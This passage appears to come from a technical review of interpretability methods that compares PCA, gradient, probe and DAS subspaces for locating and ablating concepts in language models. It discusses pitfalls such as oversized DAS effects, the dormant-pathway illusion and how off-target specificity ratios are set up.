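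They tested this in Llama-2-7B with prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They trained probes to predict the birth year from the activation at the last token of the name, then swapped the activation's component along the probe's direction between people. The intervention error below is the mean squared difference between the model's expected decade digit and the source person's decade digit.

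| Direction | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unregularised probe was the most accurate, but swapping its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model unchanged. DAS also found no direction that changed the output when it searched the space spanned by the probe's 100 components with the largest weights, so the failure wasn't due to testing the components only in their original combination.

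Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. It did in Llama, where the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out names. But Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. In that model, the unregularised probe predicted held-out targets about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet steering with it had almost no effect.

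They chose λ by its intervention error, so the selection of the ridge probe depended partly on causal effects. Each candidate was still trained only to decode, so it is informative that one came so close to DAS. The evidence covers one language model and only regression probes, whereas many concept probes are classifiers. They also tested swaps rather than ablations. In the linear case, an ablation should fail for the same reason, because its effect is proportional to the standard deviation along the removed direction.

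### The calendar study

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found a starker contrast when they asked Gemma-2-2B questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" A ridge probe with two outputs, the sine and cosine of the day's position in the year, decoded dates at layer 1 with an R² of 0.98. Projecting out the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as projecting out a random subspace. Projecting out a four-dimensional DAS subspace at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%.

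The two subspaces were about 88° apart on average. Two random planes in the model's 2,304 dimensions would average 88.3°, so the probe was no closer to the DAS subspace than chance. The pattern was similar for single-digit addition, where removing a perfect probe's direction did not reduce performance, but removing a DAS subspace reduced it by 68 points.

The probe result is good evidence that a model may not use information that a probe can decode accurately. In Pythia-1.4B, a date probe had an R² of 0.956 before the model was trained. But removing a direction at one early layer doesn't rule out that the model uses it elsewhere, since later layers may recover the dates from other positions.

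The DAS result is harder to interpret because Fadnavis and colleagues trained their subspace with the ablation in place rather than with swaps. They searched for the four directions whose removal did the most damage. Training therefore aimed for complete failure, which a subspace can cause without being specific to durations. After the ablation, none of the model's answers began with a number, and the loss rose by 69 nats. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5 nats, so the ablation did much more than remove information about dates.

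They report a null ratio of 1,050, which they call a causal specificity ratio. Its denominator is an average loss of 0.04 percentage points over 25 random subspaces. One extra wrong answer to 100 questions in one of the 25 runs would produce that average. At rank 2, the DAS subspace did nearly as much damage (38 points), but the random average was 0.20 points, so the ratio was only 190. The rank-4 ablation did 12.6 times as much damage on durations as on 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar. This off-target ratio is better evidence of specificity than the null ratio, though it is much smaller.

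### Features shared by the probe and the model

A probe's direction can also affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and recorded how often an ablation flipped its answer between "True" and "False". Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers.

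They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways to find which were responsible. One ranking used the alignment between each feature's direction and the probe's, and the other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though chance would give about two. This table shows the effect of removing 16 features at a time.

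| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score more than removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. It also took away more than twice as much of the activation's length, so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. The first set in the table was selected with activity taken into account, and removing it flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction.

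As Tiwari and colleagues removed shared features in order of importance, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The last 30 features pushed the answer the other way, so removing them partly cancelled the earlier change. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. If the denominator stayed the same, the specificity ratio at 126 features would be about a third of the ratio at 96, even though the larger set contains the smaller one.

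With 16 shared features removed, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation made the model more likely to answer "False", so the flips are weaker evidence about its representation of truth than the flip rate alone suggests.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

DAS has the opposite problem, because its training can produce effects larger than the network's own. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effects of swapping a learned subspace and swapping the entire activation at the same place. The full swap involves no training, so it shows how much of the difference between the two inputs the network passes on through that place.

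Let Δ = h_source − h_base, and let z be the log-odds of the source's answer against the base's. To first order, adding a vector v to the activation changes z by wᵀv, where w is the gradient of z. Any set of orthogonal subspaces that fills the activation space divides Δ into parts v₁, v₂, … that add up to Δ. Their effects therefore add up too:

wᵀv₁ + wᵀv₂ + … = wᵀΔ.

If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must together have a negative effect. This can happen even if the first part isolates the concept no better than the whole does.

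Suppose that the activations for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient of z is w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation changes z by 1, and so does swapping only the first coordinate. Swapping along a direction halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to each, moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and changes z by 1.207, more than swapping the whole activation does. This swap changes the second coordinate, even though it was the same for both inputs. Swapping along the perpendicular direction moves that coordinate the opposite way and changes z by −0.207.

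With one shared gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the effect of the full swap, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. The median angle in the experiments was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of about 3.3.

Minimising cross-entropy favours these oversized effects because the loss keeps falling until the new answer has a probability of 1. Suppose the log-odds are −2 on the base and +2 on the source, so the full swap has an effect of 4. The full swap gives the source's answer a probability of 0.88 and a cross-entropy of 0.127. A direction that pushes the log-odds to +4 has an effect of 6 and a cross-entropy of 0.018. DAS will therefore select this direction, although the model's log-odds on the source itself are only +2.

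Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started at the final layer's last position, where a full swap has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Some direction could significantly exceed this effect in 1,124 combinations of task and model, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the full swap, depending on the model.

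They then started from the same random directions and changed only the loss, minimising the squared difference between the effect of the learned swap and the effect of changing the input. The learned swap's effect was then typically within 3% of the full swap's. This is strong evidence that the excess came from cross-entropy rather than from a property of DAS or of the tasks.

Inside the network, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the full swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though the full swap had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with one other region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the effect of changing the input. This table shows results on the same scale for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it".

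| Place | Full swap | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last position, final layer | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Freezing attention makes later layers keep the attention weights from the base run. At "cherished", this removed nearly all of the excess. The learned direction had made the last position attend more to that word, unlike the full swap. Across all places, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess but left 90% of the full swap's total effect.

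Changing the loss target also worked for DAS, but only when the target was local. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the input still made its effect too large, because one position normally carries only part of that effect. Training it to match the effect of the full swap at the same position brought it close to that value. This doesn't prove that the learned direction carries the concept, since many directions can have the same effect. The match also isn't independent evidence of the effect's size, since DAS was trained to produce it.

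### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks methods for finding concepts by how much their swaps change the log-odds on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS came first, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of the full swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that this lead is an example of the excess they describe. When they rebuilt the comparison in six models, the full swap did about as well at DAS's best places as at its own, so DAS had not found better places to intervene.

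They also found a programming error that exchanged the base and source positions in 19 of the tasks. After correction, probes and differences of class averages rose to near the full swap's score, while DAS stayed above it. As a control, the CausalGym benchmark subtracts the score that each method achieves on arbitrary labels to give a measure called selectivity. By this measure, DAS beat the full swap only in the two smallest of nine model sizes.

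The reanalysis weakens the ranking more than it weakens the findings about grammar. CausalGym used DAS to trace how Pythia-1B handles words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence. The same path appeared in the full-swap results.

### What an oversized effect does to a ratio

Tanyel and Ayvaz did not calculate specificity ratios or test ablations, so the consequences for a ratio's numerator are an inference from their theory. For swaps in the linear case, a random subspace of rank k in d dimensions has an average effect of k/d times that of the full swap, if the effects keep their signs. The null ratio is therefore

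null ratio ≈ (learned effect / full-swap effect) × (d/k).

The second factor depends only on the dimensions, and the first includes any effect beyond that of the full swap. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, one direction that exactly reproduces the full swap should have a null ratio of about 4,096. A direction with three times that effect should have a ratio of about 12,300, without being any more specific to the concept.

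An oversized direction can raise or lower the off-target ratio. In the two-dimensional example, if the control behaviour depends only on the second coordinate, swapping the first coordinate changes the target by 1 and the control by 0, so the ratio is infinite. Swapping along the oversized direction changes the target by 1.207 and the control by 0.354, a ratio of 3.4. If the control weights were (1, −2) instead, the ratio would be 1 for the first coordinate and 8.2 for the oversized direction.

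The same algebra applies to ablation if −h replaces Δ, because ablation by projection adds the part of −h that lies in the subspace. If a subspace is trained to do as much damage as possible, as in the calendar study, part of the ratio's numerator may therefore come from the search. Nobody seems to have measured how much. Zeroing the whole activation would be a poor reference, as in the sycophancy study, and swapping in the activation from a question with different dates would be more informative.

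For swaps, a simple remedy is to report the learned subspace's effect beside the full swap's effect at the same place, and calculate the ratio with each. As a related precaution, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* reports its DAS result only as a margin above random subspaces and a baseline for leakage.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, had already shown that swapping activations along a learned direction can produce the intended output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The learned direction can combine a disconnected direction, which differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly differs between the inputs. The swap then uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one, which changes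 the output.

Their small example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the third unit normally contributes to the output. Swapping activations along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third unit unchanged. If the swapped-in activations come from an input larger by δ, the swap adds δ/2 to each of the first two units, and the output rises by 2 × δ/2 = δ. This is exactly the right change, but it comes from the second unit, which is always zero in normal operation.

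Ablation doesn't expose the problem. Projecting out the same direction turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0. The ablation appears to have erased x, but the third unit still holds it, and the second unit now cancels its contribution to the output.

In GPT-2 small, they used the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to supply the name that appears only once. They trained DAS to find a subspace encoding the order of the names at each of two places in layer 8. They then swapped the activations in each subspace between prompts and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name this removed.

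| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part its output weights can use | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the learned direction's 46.7% effect was not something the MLP normally contributes. The residual-stream direction did much better on the tests by Makelov and colleagues, who recommend searching the residual stream because every signal to later layers has to pass through it. But this direction's effect also exceeded that of the full swap, so passing the tests did not rule out an oversized effect.

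Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test in the table's second row. The test removes the part of a direction that the output weights cancel, and a large loss of effect counts as a sign of illusion. In the copying network, the direction of the third unit, which is the genuine carrier, keeps only 20% of its effect under this test, while the illusory direction keeps 40%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. Rescaling what remains to length one, as the original code did, restores the full effect of both directions, so the rescaled test can't distinguish them.

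Their second objection is about measurement. GPT-2 gets about 92% of these prompts right, so they consider an IIA of about 4% a failure to find anything. A fall in a log-odds measure can look large without changing an answer. For example, if the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it has lost half of its preference for that name but still gives it as the answer.

Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment, in which DAS changed the facts that GPT-2 XL recalled. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return one particular answer. They would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

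The objections to the test and to the single-pair training are sound, but they don't account for the full-swap result in GPT-2 small. Both sides conclude that this MLP carries little information about the order of the names. They disagree about whether a direction that could control the output tells us something useful about the network. Such a direction may help someone who wants to steer a model, but its effect is a poor numerator for a ratio meant to measure what the model normally uses. Comparing that effect with the full swap's helps, but it would miss the problem in the copying example, where the two effects are equal. The warning sign there is that the second unit takes a value it never has naturally, the kind of off-distribution activation that Grant and colleagues studied.

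### A causal subspace with the wrong label

A subspace can have a real and specific effect without encoding the concept it is named after. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) used DAS on three language models judging whether arithmetic was correct. It found an "arithmetic truth" subspace that could steer wrong judgements towards right ones. But on held-out examples, a probe trained to read the truth from this subspace performed at chance, while a probe trained to read the model's own judgement was perfect, so the subspace encoded what the model was going to answer. When the models reasoned step by step, they became more accurate by bypassing the subspace.

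Truth and judgement are easy to confuse because they coincide whenever the model is right. For example, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains DAS only on programs that the model judges correctly. It notes that IIA shows whether the subspace controls the verdict, not how well the verdict predicts correctness.

Neither a null ratio nor an off-target ratio on unrelated tasks would reveal the mislabelling, because a subspace that encodes the model's upcoming answer could far outperform random subspaces, and ablating it could leave other abilities intact. The researcher needs examples on which the candidate labels differ, such as the prompt "The key to the cabinets" when the model wrongly prefers "are". On these examples, the subspace should indicate a singular if it encodes the subject's number and a plural if it encodes the model's choice of verb.

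## PCA, gradient and learned subspaces tested side by side

No published study appears to have measured PCA, gradient and learned subspaces with the same off-target ratio. Researchers have to compare them across studies that used different tests, and most of these studies leave out at least one of the three kinds.

Tanyel and Ayvaz come closest to comparing all three side by side, but they measured only the target effect, not side effects, so their study covers only the numerator of an off-target ratio. In six small models, they swapped activations along the difference between the class averages, along the average gradient, and along a direction halfway between the two. With two classes, the difference between the averages is the direction that PCA of the class means finds. Summed over all places, swapping along this direction had 0.88 times the effect of swapping the whole activation, and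 swapping along the gradient had 0.93 times. The halfway direction had 2.11 times the effect, although it involved no training. DAS, the learned method, also exceeded the full swap at most places when trained with its usual loss, unlike the summed results for the PCA and gradient directions.

The RAVEL benchmark measures side effects, and DAS scored 17 points higher than PCA on it, but the benchmark did not include gradient subspaces. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark that reuses some of RAVEL's data, also finds that DAS consistently does best. The second-best method learns which individual entries of the activation vector to swap. Choosing among principal components or sparse autoencoder features instead generally gave no improvement. *MIB* notes that DAS has an advantage because only DAS learns its features with supervision from the causal model. Newer methods have improved on some of these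 results. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which describes activations by local regions instead of global directions, beats PCA and sparse autoencoders by 3 to 16 points on the RAVEL tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from nonlinear methods.

### Five ways to estimate a concept subspace

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compares five methods that use labelled data. Two look for directions that separate the classes. One of these uses the weights of a linear probe, and the other is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which maximises the differences between classes relative to the spread within them. The other three methods use PCA of the class means, the covariance between activations and labels, and LEACE.

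They scored each subspace by training new linear probes on the part of the activation inside it and on the part left after its removal:

- Retention is the accuracy for the target concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy for the target concept after removal.
- Purity is the error rate for another concept inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate for the other concept after removal.

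A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. An off-target ratio uses only leakage and interference, each compared with the score on the whole activation. The table below shows this comparison for BERT's representations of short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions, with losses in percentage points of probe accuracy.

| Method | Gender removed: loss on gender | Loss on profession | Ratio | Profession removed: loss on profession | Loss on gender | Ratio |
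|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 10.9 | −0.1 | none |
| LDA | 0.1 | 0.0 | none | 11.7 | −0.1 | none |
| PCA of class means | 40.9 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 44.9 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| Covariance | 40.5 | 1.2 | 34 | 44.7 | 14.3 | 3.1 |
| LEACE | 40.5 | 1.2 | 34 | 44.7 | 14.2 | 3.1 |

Completely removing either gender or profession would lower accuracy on that concept by about 45 points. When the target was profession, removing the probe and LDA subspaces eliminated only about a quarter of those points. It did not measurably lower accuracy on gender, so a researcher who looked only at side effects would rank these two methods first. The other three methods eliminated essentially all of the 45 points, but they also lowered accuracy on gender by about 14 points.

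A new probe could read gender with 99.3% accuracy from inside the original probe's subspace and with 98.7% accuracy from everything outside it, so the subspace was sufficient but not necessary for reading gender. BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, and a direction from which a probe can read a concept almost perfectly may be only one of several. PCA of class means, covariance and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove the differences between class averages.

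PCA's larger side effect on profession may come from removing an extra direction. Naowarat and colleagues take the span of the class averages, and their description suggests that they did not subtract the overall average first. If so, two classes give two directions, one of which mostly reflects what all biographies have in common. The covariance method and LEACE would remove only one direction for gender.

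The methods ranked differently on HuBERT, a speech model, where the concepts were speech sounds and speaker identity. Removing the speech-sound subspace found by PCA of class means lowered performance by 58.2 points on speech sounds and 1.0 on speakers, a ratio of 58. Covariance did equally well, and LEACE had a ratio of 53. The probe's subspace, which had given the cleanest removal for profession, was the least specific for speech sounds. Removing it lowered performance by 2.2 points on speech sounds and 2.5 on speakers, a ratio of 0.9.

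Naowarat and colleagues conclude that LEACE is the best of the five methods overall, mainly because it also does well on retention and purity. On leakage and interference alone, it has little or no advantage over the covariance method. Their study doesn't test plain PCA, gradients or DAS. All four scores come from probes, so the study also doesn't measure how any of these removals changes a model's output.

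### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, tested the output directly, but by steering rather than ablation. They used 15 tasks and ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Each example paired the actual next word with an alternative, such as "she" with "he". For both words they recorded one of three signals: the activation at the word, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation just before the word, or the gradient with respect to the model's weights. They averaged the differences between the two words' signals to get a direction.

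The detection score measures how well the direction separates examples of the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts, such as French from English and German. It is the lowest of several scores, so a direction must do well on all of them to get a high detection score. The intervention score is how far the probability of the target word moves, averaged over raising it and lowering it.

For each direction, the researchers chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping 1/(1 + average loss) on neutral text at or above 99% of its original value. If the original loss was 3 nats per token, this allows an increase of about 0.04 nats. The intervention scores are roughly comparable because every method has the same limit on general damage.

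Across all tasks and models, activation differences were best for detection and weight gradients were best for intervention. Activation gradients had about twice the intervention effect of activations, and sparse autoencoder features had the smallest average effect, at 5 percentage points. Building the directions with a small trained encoder and decoder instead usually lowered detection, and it helped intervention only when it used activations.

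A smaller experiment on five of the models added a probe and ReFT-r1, which trains a direction to make the model produce the desired words. ReFT-r1 has a similar goal to DAS, and the difference of activations can stand in for PCA of two class means, so this experiment comes closest to a three-way comparison under a shared limit on damage. The table shows results for one task of each type, averaged over the five models. Each cell gives detection (out of 100), then intervention (in percentage points).

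| Method | Gender (semantic) | Country of a city (factual) | Language of a text | Singular or plural pronoun (grammatical) | Indirect object (algorithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 100 / 11.5 | 100 / 10.1 | 96 / 0.2 | 99 / 2.7 | 95 / 8.1 |
| Activation gradients | 98 / 14.6 | 89 / 15.4 | 59 / 0.3 | 96 / 5.7 | 92 / 25.2 |
| Weight gradients | 98 / 21.9 | 91 / 13.2 | 63 / 0.8 | 95 / 5.8 | 96 / 30.8 |
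| Sparse autoencoder | 95 / 22.1 | 69 / 6.4 | 95 / 0.1 | 64 / 4.5 | 100 / 2.7 |
| Probe | 100 / 7.3 | 100 / 11.6 | 98 / 0.0 | 100 / 1.7 | 98 / 2.1 |
| ReFT-r1 | 71 / 7.9 | 51 / 1.8 | 48 / 1.3 | 74 / 7.7 | 62 / 30.1 |

For detection, the probe and the activations rank at or near the top on every type of task, and ReFT-r1 ranks last on all but pronouns. Gradient directions detect well except on language, where they do poorly. For intervention, the ranking depends much more on the task. Gradients lead on the factual task, and both kinds of gradient and ReFT-r1 have by far the largest effects on the algorithmic one. ReFT-r1 is best for pronoun number, and a sparse autoencoder feature matches the weight gradients on gender. No method changes the language task by more than about one point. Effects also vary a lot between models. For example, the probe's average of 11.6 points on countries comes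 mostly from Mistral-7B, where the effect was 43 points, while in Qwen-3.5-2B it was 0.3.

Drechsel and Herbold conclude that the best signal for detecting a concept isn't the best one for changing behaviour. The detection result is fairly convincing, but the gap in intervention partly reflects where they measured and applied each direction. The activations before "he" and "she" are identical, so a difference of activations has to be measured at the word itself, while steering has to act before the word appears. The gradients come from the position that predicts the word, which gives them an advantage in steering.

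For each direction, the researchers used the layer or set of layers with the best detection score. When they instead used every layer for all methods, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activations, but weight gradients kept theirs.

The cap covers only general damage to the model's predictions. A direction for "singular pronoun" could also shift the number of every noun and still stay within the cap. The experiment therefore shows which methods change the target most while limiting the loss of fluency, but not which ones leave closely related concepts unchanged.

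### A principal component chosen over a learned direction

PCA was the better choice in one part of a study of number comparison. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". To find out where the model stores each number, they swapped activations between prompts that differed in one number. For example, they copied activations from the run on 99 and 61 into the run on 12 and 61. A successful swap made the model answer 12, so it had transferred the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 99 itself.

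Hindupur and colleagues used DAS wherever the leading principal components had little effect, as at the position of the first number. Swapping a single learned direction there in layer 13 produced the predicted answer in 94% of held-out cases. At the position of the second number in the same layer, the learned direction partly encoded which number was larger instead of the second number's size. They therefore used the leading principal component, which tracked the second number and produced the predicted first digit in 79% of cases.

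The training examples explain how DAS could find the wrong variable. In every pair, changing the second number also changed which number was larger. A direction encoding either the second number or the comparison could produce the desired answer, and the loss did not favor either. This couldn't happen at the first number's position, because the model hadn't yet processed the second number. PCA did not use the answers, and at the second number's position, the size of that number was the largest source of variation. PCA would have been a poor choice if something else had varied more.

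Swapping only the principal component was also more specific than swapping the whole activation. The full swap produced the right first digit in 98% of cases but the right whole number in only 11.5%, because it often copied the source number's last digit too. In one case the correct result was 52, the source number was 89, and the model answered 59. Swapping only the principal component produced the right first digit in 79% of cases and the right whole number in 78.5%, so a test of the first digit alone would have made the full swap look better.

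The study doesn't report an off-target ratio for the principal component and the learned direction, so the evidence that PCA was more specific comes from what each direction encoded. A control in which only the first number changed adds little, because even a direction with no specificity would have passed it. As the researchers expected, swapping the principal component never produced the predicted change of answer in that control, but neither did swapping the whole activation at the same place.

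### What a fair comparison holds equal

These studies disagree about which method is best partly because they hold different things constant. A direct comparison of the three kinds of subspace would need to control at least the site, rank, edit size, completeness of removal and fitting data.

The site includes the layer and the token position. In the number-comparison study, PCA failed at one position and worked at another in the same layer, so a result from one site is weak evidence about the methods in general. Testing every method at the same several sites is better than selecting sites separately for each method, unless the selection uses the same rule for every method and is done on separate data.

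Rank can change a ratio more than the choice of method does. In one HuBERT experiment, Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE on recordings of 1,172 speakers and varied the number of directions.

| Directions removed | Loss on speakers | Loss on speech sounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.3 | 0.2 | about 200 |
| 200 | 64.6 | 1.0 | 65 |
| 500 | 73.1 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 700 | 76.3 | 24.4 | 3.1 |

The ratio fell more than 60-fold, although the method stayed the same. Most of the fall comes from side effects, since the loss on speakers less than doubled.

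The researcher also has to use the same edit for each subspace, such as projection around the mean. In their work on language subspaces, Punglia and colleagues separate the choice of basis from the choice of edit, and define several options for each. Using the same edit still does not make the methods fully equal. Their version of the LEACE edit keeps LEACE's guarantee of complete linear removal when they apply it to the full span of the language averages, but not when they apply it to a basis found by PCA of differences. A PCA subspace will also usually change the activation more than a gradient subspace of equal rank, and some of its side effects may come from the larger change alone.

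Methods with equal rank often don't remove a concept equally completely. The probe's directions for profession removed a quarter of the concept, while LEACE removed all of it at roughly the same rank, so the probe would need many more directions to match LEACE. It seems best to prioritize equal completeness. The researcher can vary the rank and strength of each method, compare off-target effects at the same target effect, and report the rank and edit size each method needed. Needing a much larger edit to remove the same amount is a real difference between methods. For DAS, the researcher should also report the target effect of a full swap for comparison.

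All methods should be fitted on the same data and tested on separate data. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on one group of 40 speakers, and new probes could still identify 40 other speakers with 54% accuracy after the removal. When they fitted LEACE on the probes' training recordings, accuracy fell to 2.7%, which is chance level. Learned directions can also overfit. With 16 examples, a DAS direction in the number-comparison study succeeded on all of its training cases but only 69% of new ones, so the researchers used 128. A comparison on a few dozen examples may therefore favour simple averages only because the learned methods overfit with so little data.

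The researcher must keep the off-target tasks themselves out of the fitting, because testing on separate data from the same tasks isn't enough. Suppose an ablation lowers performance by 0.80 nats on agreement and by 0.10 on each of ten control tasks. If the researcher then trains the subspace to spare five of those tasks, the drop may shrink to zero on all five and stay at 0.10 on the others. The ratio is infinite on the tasks used in training and 8 on the rest, and only the second figure measures side effects that training didn't target. Choosing a layer, rank or penalty by its effect on the control tasks causes a milder form of the same problem.

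DAS can easily include a penalty for side effects on control tasks, and gradient methods can remove those tasks' gradients, but standard PCA has no way to use the control tasks. If only DAS uses them, the comparison measures the value of that extra information as well as the method. A researcher who wants to train with control tasks could give every method the same ones, perhaps removing their directions after running PCA, and then calculate the ratio on different tasks.

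The table below lists how PCA, gradient and learned subspaces usually fail, with learned subspaces divided by training goal. A method that usually fails to remove the target concept can also damage other concepts, and vice versa.

| Subspace | What it optimises | Usual failure | Half of the off-target ratio that this distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance of the activations, class means or differences | It includes high-variance directions that many behaviours use | Denominator: large side effects lower the ratio |
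| Gradient | Sensitivity of a chosen output to small changes | It finds directions along which activations hardly vary, or which affect a particular word and not the concept | Numerator: the ablation does little, or its effect has the wrong label |
| Learned by a probe | Accuracy of predicting the concept | It finds information that the model doesn't use, or one of several copies | Numerator: the target effect is too small |
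| Learned by DAS | Probability of the desired output after a swap | It changes the output more than the model's own activations do, or through a different variable | Numerator: the target effect is too large, or has the wrong label |
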